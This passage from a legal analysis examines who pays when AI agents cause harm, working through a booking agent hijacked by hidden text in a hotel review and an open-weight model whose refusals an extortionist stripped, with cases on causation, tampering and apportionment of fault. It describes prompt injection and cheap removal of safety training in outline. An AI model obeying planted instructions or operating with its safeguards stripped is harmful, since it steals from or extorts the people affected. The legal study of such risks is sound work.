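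The Directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so a student who publishes a small model as a hobby would be safe from a claim under it. A company that gives away its weights to attract paying customers to its other services would find it much harder to argue that its activity isn't commercial. Many open-weight licences also restrict how people may use the model, so some of these models may not count as free and open-source software.

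The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* and similar official summaries state that the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If a developer sold an agent in November 2026 and it injures someone in 2028, the older regime will normally govern the claim, unless a later modification was large enough to bring the agent under the new rules. The status of software is much less certain under the older regime.

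Each EU country must also write the Directive into its own law by 9 December (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Progress has been slow. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first national adoption only around the start of 2026. The May version of Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) listed Austria among the countries that had not finished, and in June Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many countries were making little progress.

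Delay matters because a directive binds governments and doesn't by itself create claims against private companies. If a country misses the deadline, its judges must interpret existing law to fit the Directive where possible, but can't contradict the words of a national statute. A person injured in Vienna might then have a weaker claim than someone injured by the same agent in a country that acted on time. CMS says Northern Ireland must implement the new rules, so product liability will differ within the UK too.

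The Directive covers some losses that older product laws left out. Inside Privacy lists psychological harm and property damage of any amount, whereas the previous rules excluded property damage below a fixed threshold. Neither addition helps the main claims in the two running cases, because the travel company's customers lost only money and the clinic is not a natural person. A customer who developed a medically recognised anxiety disorder after the theft could claim for the disorder, but would have to prove that the theft caused it.

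### When the loss is only financial

American claimants face a similar obstacle in the economic loss rule, which usually prevents people who have suffered no injury or property damage from recovering financial losses in negligence or product liability. Courts mainly reason that financial losses from one mistake can spread almost without limit, and that businesses can often protect themselves through contracts.

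The *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) show how strict the rule can be. A leak from a storage facility drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses lost most of their customers for months. California's supreme court accepted that the losses were real and foreseeable, but it refused to let the businesses recover lost income in negligence because the gas had not injured them or damaged their property. The court also saw no workable way to decide which businesses were close enough to qualify.

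Courts have reached conflicting decisions over stolen card details. In 2009 a federal appeals court, applying Massachusetts law, upheld the dismissal of negligence claims by banks that lost money on cards after hackers took the card data from the retailer TJX. The court treated the harm as purely financial. In 2013 another federal appeals court, applying New Jersey law, allowed similar claims against the payment company Heartland to proceed. Heartland could foresee exactly which banks a theft would hurt, and those banks might otherwise have had no remedy.

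Like the banks in the Heartland case, the travel company's customers have no contract with the company they are suing, here the model's developer, and never had a chance to negotiate one. But the developer, unlike Heartland, didn't know who they were and never held their card data. In many states a judge could dismiss the claim against the developer without considering whether the model was defective. Pennsylvania's decision in *Dittman* suggests that the customers have a better chance against the travel company, which chose to collect their data.

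Whether the clinic can recover its $10 million loss depends on how the loss came about. An English case, *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), illustrates where courts draw the line. Contractors cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the metal that spoiled and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 profit it would have made on four more batches that it had no power to melt.

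Suppose the agent destroyed $2 million of scanners and the clinic lost $3 million in income because it couldn't use them. The clinic could probably claim both amounts from a party that was otherwise liable. The other $5 million might be income that it lost because its records were locked. Recovering that sum may depend on whether the court regards the records as property, and American courts disagree about whether data is property.

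| Loss | Under the EU Directive | Under American tort law |
|---|---|---|
| The travel customers' $1,000,000 | Not covered, because it is purely financial | Barred in many states, allowed in some |
| The clinic's damaged scanners and the income lost as a result | Not covered, because the clinic is not a natural person | Usually recoverable |
| The clinic's income lost because its records were locked | Not covered, for the same reason | Uncertain, and may depend on whether data is property |
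| A patient's injury when equipment failed | Covered | Recoverable |
| A private person's destroyed family photographs | Covered | Uncertain, for the same reason as the clinic's records |

Even where the loss is recoverable, the claimant would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and that it caused the loss. The law therefore gives the most protection to an injured patient, who appears in neither running case. It gives the least to someone whose money is stolen, although money is what most people who hijack agents want.

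## Deciding whether another person's crime or tampering frees the earlier parties

A company that was careless, or whose model was defective, can still argue that somebody else did the damage. In the hijacking case an attacker planted the review, and in the unleashing case the extortionist removed the model's refusals before he launched his agent. Lawyers call this kind of later act an intervening act. American courts usually call it a superseding cause when it frees the earlier party from liability.

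### The general rule

Judges once tended to treat the last wrongdoer as the only legal cause of an injury. Under section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, however, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or makes that misconduct possible. Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. A later crime therefore cuts off the earlier party's liability only if it falls outside those risks. The older *Restatement (Second)* reached much the same result in different words, according to Open Casebook, a site for free law textbooks.

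Suppose the travel company was careless in giving its agent card details, because a stranger might use a review to steal them. A stranger then did that, so the crime doesn't free the company. But if the thief used a stolen card to rent a car and ran over a pedestrian, the pedestrian would have no claim against the company, because preventing road accidents is not a reason to protect card details.

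Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, object that the Restatement presents a recommendation as a description of existing law. They list many cases in which judges refused to hold people liable for enabling someone else's wrong, including people who cosigned car loans for bad drivers and companies whose phones distracted drivers. In their view, courts impose this kind of liability only on narrower grounds. One is lending a car or a gun to someone known to be unfit to use it, though most states exempt a person who sells the car, because a seller no longer controls it. The objection therefore helps a developer that publishes its weights more than it helps the travel company, which was running the agent itself when the theft happened.

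The choice of rule also affects whether a judge or a jury decides the case. Under the Restatement, a jury usually decides whether a crime was among the foreseeable risks. The rules that Goldberg and Zipursky defend let judges dismiss claims more often before a jury hears them.

### Hijacked aircraft

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, relatives of people killed in two of the crashes sued Boeing, which had made both planes, alleging that the cockpit doors were too easy to force. Boeing replied that the hijackers' crime had broken the chain of causation. In *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003), Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss the claims. He noted that terrorists had hijacked planes before, and that others had blown themselves up to kill as many people as possible. Nobody had combined the two, but he reasoned that Boeing did not have to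 foresee exactly how the injuries would happen. In his view, a crash after intruders took over the cockpit was the very risk that Boeing should have foreseen.

Boeing also argued that the doors were not defective, because hijackers were not their intended users. Hellerstein answered that the intended users were the pilots and passengers, who wanted the doors to stay shut. On Boeing's reasoning, no maker of doors and locks could be liable for a break-in. A developer that said it never meant attackers to use its model would face the same answer, since training models to resist hidden instructions is meant to benefit its customers.

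The ruling came before the parties had gathered evidence, so it did not establish that the doors were defective or that Boeing had been careless. It also left in place earlier decisions for defendants. In a 1963 Virginia case, a six-year-old boy threw a railway switch under a stopped freight train, and several cars derailed when the train moved off. The railway was not liable, partly because it had used such switches for more than forty years and nobody had tampered with this one before. Two appeals courts had also freed the makers of fertiliser that terrorists used in the 1993 World Trade Center and 1995 Oklahoma City bombings. Those courts held that the makers did not have to anticipate that criminals would mix a useful product with other ingredients to make a bomb.

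The switch and cockpit door cases differ mostly in what had happened beforehand. A company whose agent was hijacked through a hotel review in 2021, before anyone had publicised prompt injection, could have compared itself to the railway. The travel company can't, because warnings about prompt injection had been published for years.

Foreseeability also limits who can sue. FindLaw's *The District Court Decision in the Remaining 9/11 Litigation* describes a later ruling in which Hellerstein held that American Airlines owed no duty to people harmed by a different airline's hijacked plane. By the same reasoning, the travel company would probably owe no duty to a rival's customers if the attacker used the same trick on the rival's agent.

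### Cars with the key in the ignition

Courts have disagreed for decades about whether drivers who leave the key in the car are liable for harm a thief causes with it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck in a public alley with the key in the ignition, and within two hours a stranger drove it away and ran over the plaintiff. A local regulation required drivers to lock unattended vehicles, and the court held the truck's owner liable because the regulation existed to prevent this kind of accident. The court reasoned that if conduct is careless because someone else might misbehave, that person's misbehaviour doesn't excuse it.

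The California Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954). A thief took Mrs Stanley's car from a San Francisco street and hit a motorcyclist minutes later. The city's ordinance against leaving keys in cars stated that it had no bearing on civil cases, so the court set it aside and considered whether she owed the motorcyclist a duty. It decided that she did not. The court reasoned that the law lets owners lend their cars unless they know the borrower is incompetent, even though lending makes it certain that someone else will drive, whereas leaving a key behind only makes that possible.

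Goldberg and Zipursky report that, in the typical case, about twice as many states bar such claims as allow them. English law is similar. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), the Court of Appeal rejected a claim over a cyclist killed by a thief who had taken an unattended minibus with its key in the ignition.

Those rulings protect ordinary owners but may not protect manufacturers. The Sixth Circuit's *Moshi v. Kia America, Inc.* (2025) concerned Kia and Hyundai cars that someone with little skill could steal in under 90 seconds. According to the complaints, the cars lacked immobilisers, devices costing about $170 that stop an engine from starting without the right key. By 2015, 96% of other makers' cars had them, compared with 26% of Kias and Hyundais. Teenagers stole two of the cars and crashed them, killing one driver and badly injuring another.

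Ohio's highest court had twice refused to hold owners liable for a thief's driving, and the trial judge applied those decisions to the carmakers. The appeals court reversed by two votes to one, holding that a court must judge foreseeability from the defendant's position and that Ohio expects a manufacturer to be an expert on its own product. An ordinary owner doesn't read crash statistics, but the carmakers were subject to a federal anti-theft standard adopted because, by the regulator's figures, about 18% of stolen cars ended up in accidents.

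The dissenting judge thought the Ohio decisions rested on policy rather than on what owners could foresee. Ohio's court had accepted that stolen cars crash more often and still refused to make owners insurers against thieves. That seems a fair reading of the older cases, but it is less clear that the same policy should protect a company that sold millions of cars without a cheap, standard safeguard.

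The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, nearly ruled on the same point. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit (2025) asked it whether the two carmakers had owed cities in the state a duty of reasonable care, and it agreed to answer in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025). But the parties settled in April 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had urged the court to reject a duty based on foreseeability alone.

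### Stolen data and the hijacking case

Data-breach cases are closer to a hijacked agent, because the theft itself is the harm. In the cases about keys left in cars, the thief also had to drive badly before anyone was hurt. The court in *Richards* conceded that Mrs Stanley had been careless with the car as property, and that the thief's act would not excuse that carelessness. The travel company's customers are more like people who had left their luggage in the car than like the motorcyclist.

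In *Dittman v. UPMC*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court allowed employees of a medical centre to claim for financial losses after hackers stole their records. The court below had reasoned that a third party's crime is a superseding cause unless the defendant realised, or should have realised, that it was likely, and had noted that the employees did not allege any specific threat of a breach. The supreme court rejected its conclusion. According to Fenwick's *Pennsylvania High Court’s Dittman Ruling Makes It Harder To Dismiss Data Breach*, it found that the theft was within the scope of the risk the medical centre had created by the way it collected and stored the data. The hackers' crime therefore didn't remove the centre's duty.

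The Eleventh Circuit reached a similar result under Georgia law in *Ramirez v. The Paradies Shops, LLC* (2023), after criminals obtained the Social Security numbers of current and former employees in a ransomware attack. The court let the negligence claim go ahead. According to the law firm Orrick (2023), the court held that a jury should generally decide whether a company could reasonably foresee a criminal attack.

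On this reasoning, the attacker's crime would not free the travel company. Under California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the company would have to prove that the attacker acted later, that a reasonable person would find the attacker's conduct highly unusual or extraordinary, that the company had no reason to expect it, and that the harm differed in kind from what anyone could have expected. Nobody who had read the published warnings would find hidden text in a hotel review extraordinary, and stolen card details are the harm those warnings describe.

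A company can't treat its own agent's decision as an intervening act that frees it from responsibility, because such an act must come from an independent actor and the law treats the agent as a tool.

The developer has a better argument than the travel company. The attacker's crime helps it no more than it helps the travel company, but the travel company also chose to give the agent access to both card details and strangers' text. That choice may free the developer if the combination was outside the risks that made the developer's conduct careless. If the travel company's engineers had ignored a plain warning from the developer, a court might well decide that their informed choice broke the chain of causation. It would not do so if the developer had advertised the model for booking agents that handle payments.

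### When someone removes a guard

Manufacturers faced the problem of tampering long before anyone removed the refusals from a language model. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had bought a moulding machine that could not run while its safety gate was open. The company cut a hole in the gate so that it could mould beads directly onto a nylon cord. A 17-year-old worker put his hand through the hole, and the machine crushed it. A jury put 40% of the fault on the manufacturer.

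New York's highest court reversed, holding that a manufacturer isn't liable, in negligence or strict liability, when a later alteration substantially changes the product and causes the injury. The manufacturer knew, or should have known, that the gate made this work impossible, but even a foreseeable alteration did not make the manufacturer liable. It had a duty to sell a safe machine, but it did not have to design safety features that nobody could defeat.

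*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) involved another 17-year-old, who lost his right hand and part of his forearm in a supermarket's meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard in 1961, but someone at the supermarket had removed the guard. Soon after the sale, Hobart learned that many customers were removing the guards and began putting warnings on new machines, but this one had none. The same New York court held that *Robinson* did not rule out a claim for failure to warn. Redesigning a machine so that nobody can defeat its guard may be expensive or impossible, but a warning label costs very little. A manufacturer may also have to warn customers if it learns after the sale how they are misusing its product.

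The two decisions are largely compatible, since *Robinson* limits what a manufacturer must build and *Liriano* deals with what it must tell people. New York's courts have also narrowed *Robinson* in two ways that matter for AI models. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a forklift was sold with an overhead guard that was easy to remove. The court let the case go to trial because the manufacturer might have deliberately built the truck for use without the guard. In *Hoover v. New Holland* (2014), the owner of a digging machine had removed a plastic shield after it wore out. The court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because a jury could find that the shield had been too weak for ordinary use.

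### A jailbroken hosted model

*Robinson* concerns alterations made after a product has left the manufacturer's control, but a hosted model never leaves its developer's control. A user who jailbreaks the model doesn't alter it either, because the weights stay the same. The user has found a way around its safeguards while they still appear to be working.

The tampering defence therefore helps the developer little, and its own conduct remains open to examination because it can intervene. Suppose the extortionist had jailbroken a hosted model on Monday, the developer's monitoring had flagged his account on Tuesday, and the agent had attacked the clinic on Friday. The clinic would complain mainly that the developer left the account open for those three days, and less about the jailbreak. If nothing had flagged the account, the clinic would have to show that a careful developer would have noticed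 the misuse.

The duty to warn in *Liriano* rested on what Hobart learned about its customers after the sale. A company that hosts a model learns far more about misuse than Hobart did, and it can fix the model instead of only warning people.

### An altered open-weight model

The case of the extortionist's model is much closer to *Robinson*. The developer published a model with working refusals, and somebody destroyed that key safety feature after the model left the developer's control. In New York that would probably defeat a claim that the design was defective. A failure-to-warn claim like the one in *Liriano* wouldn't help the clinic either. The extortionist removed the refusals deliberately, so a warning about the danger wouldn't have stopped him, and the clinic never saw the developer's documentation.

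A warning from the original developer could help users who don't know that a model has been altered. A small business might download a repackaged model without realising that someone had removed its refusals, then connect it to customers' accounts. If the developer knew that such copies were circulating under its name, it could post a notice on its own page with little effort.

The clinic might do better with *Lopez*. Many open-weight licences allow users to modify the model, so the clinic could argue that the developer made a product for people to alter. The developer would answer that it allowed retraining for honest purposes, which differs from building a model for use without refusals. That answer would be weaker if the developer's instructions showed users how to turn the refusals off.

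*Hoover* may matter more, though for a different victim. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that retraining a model on ordinary, harmless examples could weaken its refusals even when nobody intended that. Safeguards that wear away during normal use resemble the plastic shield, so someone harmed by an honest company's retrained model could argue that the original safeguards were too fragile. That argument is weaker when someone removes the safeguards on purpose, as the extortionist did.

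Other states protect manufacturers less than New York does, and may hold a maker liable for an alteration it should have foreseen. The Sixth Circuit mentions Ohio decisions under which a lift manufacturer may be liable for injuries even after a vandal has tampered with the lift. A developer could hardly claim that it did not foresee the removal of refusals. The clinic would still need to show that the developer did something wrong, and the older cases support different answers on that point. The misuse was common and well known, as it was with the stolen Kias. But Kia could have fitted a $170 part that nearly all its competitors used. An open-weight model is more like fertiliser in this respect, because no developer has an equivalent part that would keep refusals in place once the weights are public.

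The clinic then has to argue that publishing the model was careless, and showing that the extortion was foreseeable isn't enough by itself. If publication was careless because criminals would strip the model's safeguards and use it for extortion, the extortionist's crime is the risk that made publication careless, and under section 34 it doesn't free the developer. If publication was reasonable despite that risk, the developer wasn't careless, and the clinic loses without the question of intervening acts arising.

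After publication, other parties have more control than the developer. A model-sharing site can delete a copy, and a cloud company can shut down a server that is attacking a clinic. If the cloud company received a credible report of the attack and left the server running, the clinic might have a better claim against it than against the developer.

### Where statutes draw the line

The EU's Product Liability Directive avoids much of this argument. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person isn't reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer can still seek to recover money from the third party under national law, and the injured person's own fault can reduce the award. But the rule applies only if the product was defective. A patient injured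 in the attack on the clinic would have to show that the model was defective when the developer released it, perhaps because its refusals were too easy to remove, and the developer would reply that the extortionist created the defect.

European and American lawmakers have also tried to specify when a person who changes a product takes over responsibility for it.

| Rule | What triggers it | What follows |
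|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive, Articles 4 and 8 | A substantial modification outside the original manufacturer's control, after which the modifier supplies the product or puts it into service | The modifier counts as a manufacturer |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Substantially modifying a high-risk system, putting one's own name on it, or repurposing another system so that it becomes high-risk | The modifier takes on the provider's duties for that system |
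| European Commission guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) | Modifying a model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original | The modifier generally counts as the provider of the modified model |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Fine-tuning (further training) of a very large model that costs more than $10 million and passes a set amount of computing | The result counts as a new model with its own developer |

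Under the Directive, existing product safety rules determine which modifications are substantial. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Removing a model's refusals plainly increases the hazard, but any competent risk assessment of an open-weight model would foresee it. The change might therefore not count as substantial, which would leave responsibility with the original developer. A developer whose assessment ignored the possibility would have a better argument that responsibility had moved, even though its assessment was worse. A hobbyist who posts a model without refusals for free would probably escape liability anyway, under the Directive's exception for non-commercial software.

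Article 25 wouldn't apply in either running case, because neither booking nor extortion is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. It would apply if a hospital turned a general-purpose agent into a system for prioritising emergency patients. The hospital would then take on the provider's duties. Unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it would have to cooperate with the hospital. These regulatory duties don't in themselves entitle a victim to compensation.

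The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make a deployer liable as a developer in two cases, according to Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith. The deployer would be liable if it made unauthorised or unanticipated changes to a system's purpose, function or intended use, or if it deliberately misused the system and caused harm. Unlike the Commission's guidelines and SB 1047, the rule sets no computing-power threshold.

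### Whether computing power is a sensible test

A threshold based on computing power has advantages. A company usually knows roughly how much it used, and a regulator can check the bills. The threshold also protects small businesses. If the travel company retrains a model on a few thousand hotel descriptions, it would make little sense to demand the same documentation from it as from the laboratory that spent millions building the model. Large amounts of further training can also add new abilities, and whoever adds them is in the best position to test for them.

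Removing safeguards costs almost nothing by comparison. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, including the largest, on a single graphics processor with a budget of under $200. Other methods edit the weights directly, without retraining. Suppose the model in the unleashing case took $60 million of computing to train. The extortionist, who has $50,000, would have to spend more than $20 million to exceed the Commission's threshold. A $200 alteration would cost one hundred-thousandth of that, and would also fall far below the $10 million threshold in SB 1047.

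The two differ below the line. Under SB 1047, a cheap alteration would not have released the original developer from its duty to take reasonable care over the altered copy. But the bill covered only very large models and catastrophic harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, so the clinic's $10 million loss would not have qualified. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who makes a cheap alteration doesn't become a provider. That person can still be liable in negligence and, in some circumstances, guilty of supplying a tool for crime.

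Computing power is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding who must write documentation and test a model's abilities, but responsibility for a missing safeguard would be better decided by what the alteration did. A person who knowingly disables a model's refusals and passes it on should answer for the added danger, however little computing power the work took. Mukherjee and Chang would help a court do this by mapping how each party contributed to the harm and listing fine-tuners separately from developers, deployers and users.

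A test based on what the alteration did is harder to apply. A model's refusals can weaken by accident, and a researcher who removes them to study the model may have good reasons to publish the result. A court would have to consider what the modifier knew, who could download the model and whether the modifier described the change honestly. Repackaging adds to the difficulty, because one person may remove the refusals, a second may compress the model and a third may build it into an application. A threshold based on computing power would miss all three, even if the application's only function were to write extortion notes.

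## Dividing the loss and collecting it

When an outsider's crime doesn't relieve the earlier parties of liability, two or more of them may be liable for the same loss. A court then has to set each party's share and decide who bears the shortfall if one of them can't pay.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so if the attacker has vanished, the victim never receives the attacker's share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one liable party. That party may then claim contribution, meaning repayment of the others' shares. English law generally uses joint and several liability, as does the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. American states differ, and many keep it only for certain losses. California, for example, keeps it for financial losses but not for pain and suffering.

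### How a court sets the shares

An American jury usually assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility, based on how badly that party behaved and how much its conduct contributed to the harm. The jury doesn't have to explain the result. In England, a judge weighs much the same things and gives reasons.

In the hijacking case, the attacker behaved far worse than the travel company, but the theft could not have happened if the company had kept card details away from its agent. Some American courts think it makes no sense to compare deliberate and careless wrongdoing, and that it is unfair for a careless party to pay less because of the very crime it had a duty to prevent. Case Clips' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), an Indiana court bulletin's extract from a ruling on a death at a motel, lists decisions of this kind from Kansas, Florida and Tennessee. Indiana, Alaska, Idaho and North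 Dakota do compare the two.

In states that compare careless and intentional fault and use several liability, the travel company has an incentive to shift fault to the missing attacker, because each percentage point it shifts saves it $10,000 and costs its customers the same amount. Bublick (2008), in *Upside Down?*, argues that courts should avoid at least some of these comparisons and, when they do allow them, should uphold the jury's split even if the careless party gets the larger share.

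### The World Trade Center bombing

One jury did give the careless party the larger share. On 26 February 1993, two terrorists set off a bomb in a rented van in the garage under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. The New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Matter of World Trade Ctr. Bombing Litig.* (2011) records that 648 plaintiffs sued the Port Authority, the public body that owned the complex, for failing to secure the garage.

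In 1985 the Authority's own planning office had described almost exactly this attack, in which a driver parks a vehicle containing a time bomb in the public garage and walks away. The office suggested closing the garage to the public, or at least guarding the entrances and inspecting vehicles at random. Managers kept it open to the public, partly to avoid losing parking revenue, although only 400 of its 2,000 spaces were public. In the Authority's favor, a consultant who scored the vulnerability of different areas in 1991 gave the garage a 7 on a scale from 0 to 350.

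In 2005 the jury put 68% of the fault on the Port Authority and 32% on the bombers. Whether the Authority's share was above 50% mattered more than the exact figure. Under a New York statute, a defendant with 50% of the fault or less owes only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering, but a defendant with more than 50% can owe all of them. On a $10 million award for pain and suffering, raising the Authority's share of the fault from 50% to 51% would raise its bill from $5 million to $10 million. The plaintiffs' lawyer had begged the jury to find "at least 51 percent", according to *Steering Committee v Port Auth* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2007).

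The Authority argued that its share should be at most 20%. It relied on two subway cases in which appeals courts had ordered new trials unless the plaintiffs accepted a split that assigned 80% to the attackers. In one, a clerk was asleep while strangers beat a passenger. In the other, a driver was going too fast to stop when someone pushed a man in front of the train.

On appeal in 2008, the New York courts upheld the 68/32 split. The judges would have rejected it if they had considered only who behaved worse. But the Port Authority's senior managers had deliberately left a known weakness in place for years, and the bombers' plan relied on it. The clerk and the driver had made brief mistakes, and the attacks on the passengers didn't depend on those mistakes.

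The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, threw out the judgment in 2011 by four votes to three (Insurance Journal's *Port Authority Cleared of Negligence Claims in ’93 WTC Bombing* (2011)). It held that the Authority was immune because it had been exercising a government's discretion over how to protect the public. Antonio Ruiz, the plaintiff in the appeal, lost an award of $824,100. Another victim, Linda Nash, had a $4.4 million judgment that became final about ten weeks before the ruling because the Authority had failed to appeal in time (New York Court of Appeals' *Nash v Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J* (2013)). The Authority still tried to cancel it. AP's *Court restores $5.2M award in 1993 WTC blast* reported that a court had reinstated her award and that the Authority planned another appeal.

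The 2011 ruling was based on immunity, not on a finding that 68% of the fault was too much for a careless party. A travel company has no such immunity. If its manager had set aside a warning about hidden instructions in hotel reviews, a jury could follow the New York jury's reasoning and assign the company more fault than the thief. If an engineer had only mistyped one permission setting, the subway cases would be the better comparison.

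### When a careless party owes the criminal's share

Under Section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000), a party that is liable for failing to protect the victim from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong owes the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The rule is meant to apply even in states that otherwise use several liability.

Suppose a jury gives the attacker 50% of the fault, the travel company 30% and the developer 20%. Under section 14, the customers could collect $800,000 from the travel company (its own $300,000 plus the attacker's $500,000) and the other $200,000 from the developer. If the developer was also careless about the specific risk of hijacking, the customers could collect the attacker's share from either company.

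In the motel case, Indiana's intermediate appeals court adopted section 14, according to Case Clips' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2012). It distinguished two people who are independently careless from a careless owner who failed to prevent someone else's foreseeable crime. A year later, the state's supreme court declined to adopt the section. Indiana's legislature had abolished joint and several liability for such cases, along with the right to contribution. The judges thought it would be incongruous to make the motel's owner pay for the killer without letting him claim the money back. They added that a jury could still give a careless owner the larger share.

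States that refuse to compare deliberate and careless fault can reach much the same result. If the jury may not give the attacker a share, the two companies' shares must add up to 100%. If their ratio stays at 30 to 20, the travel company would bear 60% and the developer 40%, and the customers would recover their full loss even under several liability.

### The two cases in figures

The percentages here are assumptions, because few precedents show who owes damages when an agent causes harm (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The hijacking case uses the shares already given. In the unleashing case, the extortionist has 90% of the fault and the developer 10%, assuming the developer is liable at all, which is doubtful.

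| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| **Hijacking case** | | |
| Travel company pays | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Developer pays | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Customers receive | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Unleashing case** | | |
| Extortionist pays | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Developer pays | $1,000,000 | $9,950,000 |
| Clinic receives | $1,050,000 | $10,000,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the customers in the hijacking case could collect the full $1,000,000 from the travel company, which would then claim contribution from the developer. If the two companies divide the attacker's unpaid $500,000 in the same ratio as their own shares, as in the table, the travel company takes on $300,000 of it and the developer $200,000. If the law let the travel company recover only the developer's original 20%, the travel company would pay $800,000 in total.

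Joint and several liability seems clearly fairer here. Either customers who did nothing wrong or the two companies whose failures made the theft possible must bear the attacker's $500,000 share. If the companies bear it, each pays twice its original share, a heavy but not absurd burden.

The unleashing case is much harder. Under several liability, the clinic bears $8,950,000 of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays $9,950,000, almost ten times its share, because the extortionist has no money. The developer would owe the same amount if the jury had given it 1% instead of 10%, although under several liability it would then owe only $100,000. With joint and several liability, the parties would therefore argue almost entirely about whether the developer was at fault at all, and a developer with a fairly good defence might settle to avoid the risk.

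The New York statute wouldn't protect this developer, even though its share is far below 50%, because the statute limits liability only for losses such as pain and suffering, and the clinic lost money and equipment. Elsewhere, the developer could owe the extortionist's 90% as well as its own share under Section 14, if a court found that publishing the model was careless because of the risk of extortion and that the developer had a duty to protect the clinic from that risk.

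Some states use a compromise that spreads an uncollectable share among everyone at fault, including the victim. Suppose the clinic had ignored a security update and the jury assigned 10% of the fault to the clinic, 10% to the developer and 80% to the extortionist. After the extortionist paid his $50,000, the developer and the clinic would each bear half of the remaining $9,950,000, or $4,975,000. This rule is sensible when the victim was careless, but if the clinic did everything right, the developer would still bear the entire remainder.

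Making the developer cover the extortionist's share is easier to justify if the developer was seriously careless than if it made a debatable decision to publish. A jury can assign a seriously careless developer a higher percentage of fault, but in this case the percentage affects what the developer pays only under several liability.

### Splits fixed in advance

Deciding each party's share of the loss after every theft is slow and expensive. Since October 2024, British payment rules have avoided this problem for fraud in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. The victim's bank must normally repay the victim within five working days, up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money must cover half of the repayment, regardless of which bank was more at fault. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. A bank can refuse to repay a customer who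 was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable to the fraud.

An equal split would cost the travel company and the developer $500,000 each, instead of the $600,000 and $400,000 in the table. The developer would pay $100,000 more than a jury would have ordered. If a lawsuit over percentages would have cost the two companies more than $100,000 in total, the fixed split would save money overall. However, agents vary much more than bank transfers, which are similar and follow common rules, so an equal split would often be badly wrong. An equal split would be hard to defend if the developer had told the travel company not to combine card details with strangers' text.

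Under payment law, who bears the loss from a hijacked agent's payment can also depend on whether the account holder authorised it. Suppose a woman lets an agent use her bank account to pay hotel deposits, and hidden text in a listing makes it send $5,000 to a thief. Her bank will usually have to refund the money if she didn't authorise the payment.

In the United States, the main rule for bank accounts covers transfers that someone else initiates without the customer's actual authority and that bring her no benefit. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her access details were stolen, she normally loses no more than $50. If she tells it later, she can lose up to $500, or more if she doesn't report a transfer within 60 days of its appearing on a statement. But the rule excludes transfers by anyone she gave the means of access to, unless she has told the bank that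 this person is no longer authorised.

The bank could argue that she authorised whatever the agent paid by giving it access, but the exception concerns a person, and the law treats an agent as a tool. The bank's better argument is that someone who uses a tool is responsible for what it does, in line with the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Perplexity's shopping assistant. She could answer that the thief was the one using the tool, much as a thief uses a stolen card. Wu's test of whose errand the agent was running would also favour her. Her argument seems better because she never asked anyone to pay the thief and got nothing in return, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

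The British rules could leave her without either kind of protection. The bank might say that she authorised the payment by giving the agent access, which would defeat an ordinary claim for an unauthorised payment. It might also say that the newer reimbursement rule does not cover her, because it protects people whom criminals deceive and the criminals deceived only her software. Regulators could close that gap by clarifying that deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer.

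Mistakes without an attacker are different. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The payment would probably count as authorised, because the user gave the agent authority to book and received a room. The firm notes that the AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, doesn't allocate losses from unauthorised acts by agents, and that existing payment rules are only partial analogies.

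The same payment rules would change who first bears the loss in the hijacking case. If the thief used the stolen details of American credit cards, federal law would limit each cardholder's loss to $50. The card issuers would bear most of the rest and might try to recover it from the travel company, as banks did after the thefts at TJX and Heartland.

### How contracts move the loss

A company can also agree with its suppliers and customers on who will pay. A cap limits how much one party can claim from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability, usually including their legal costs.

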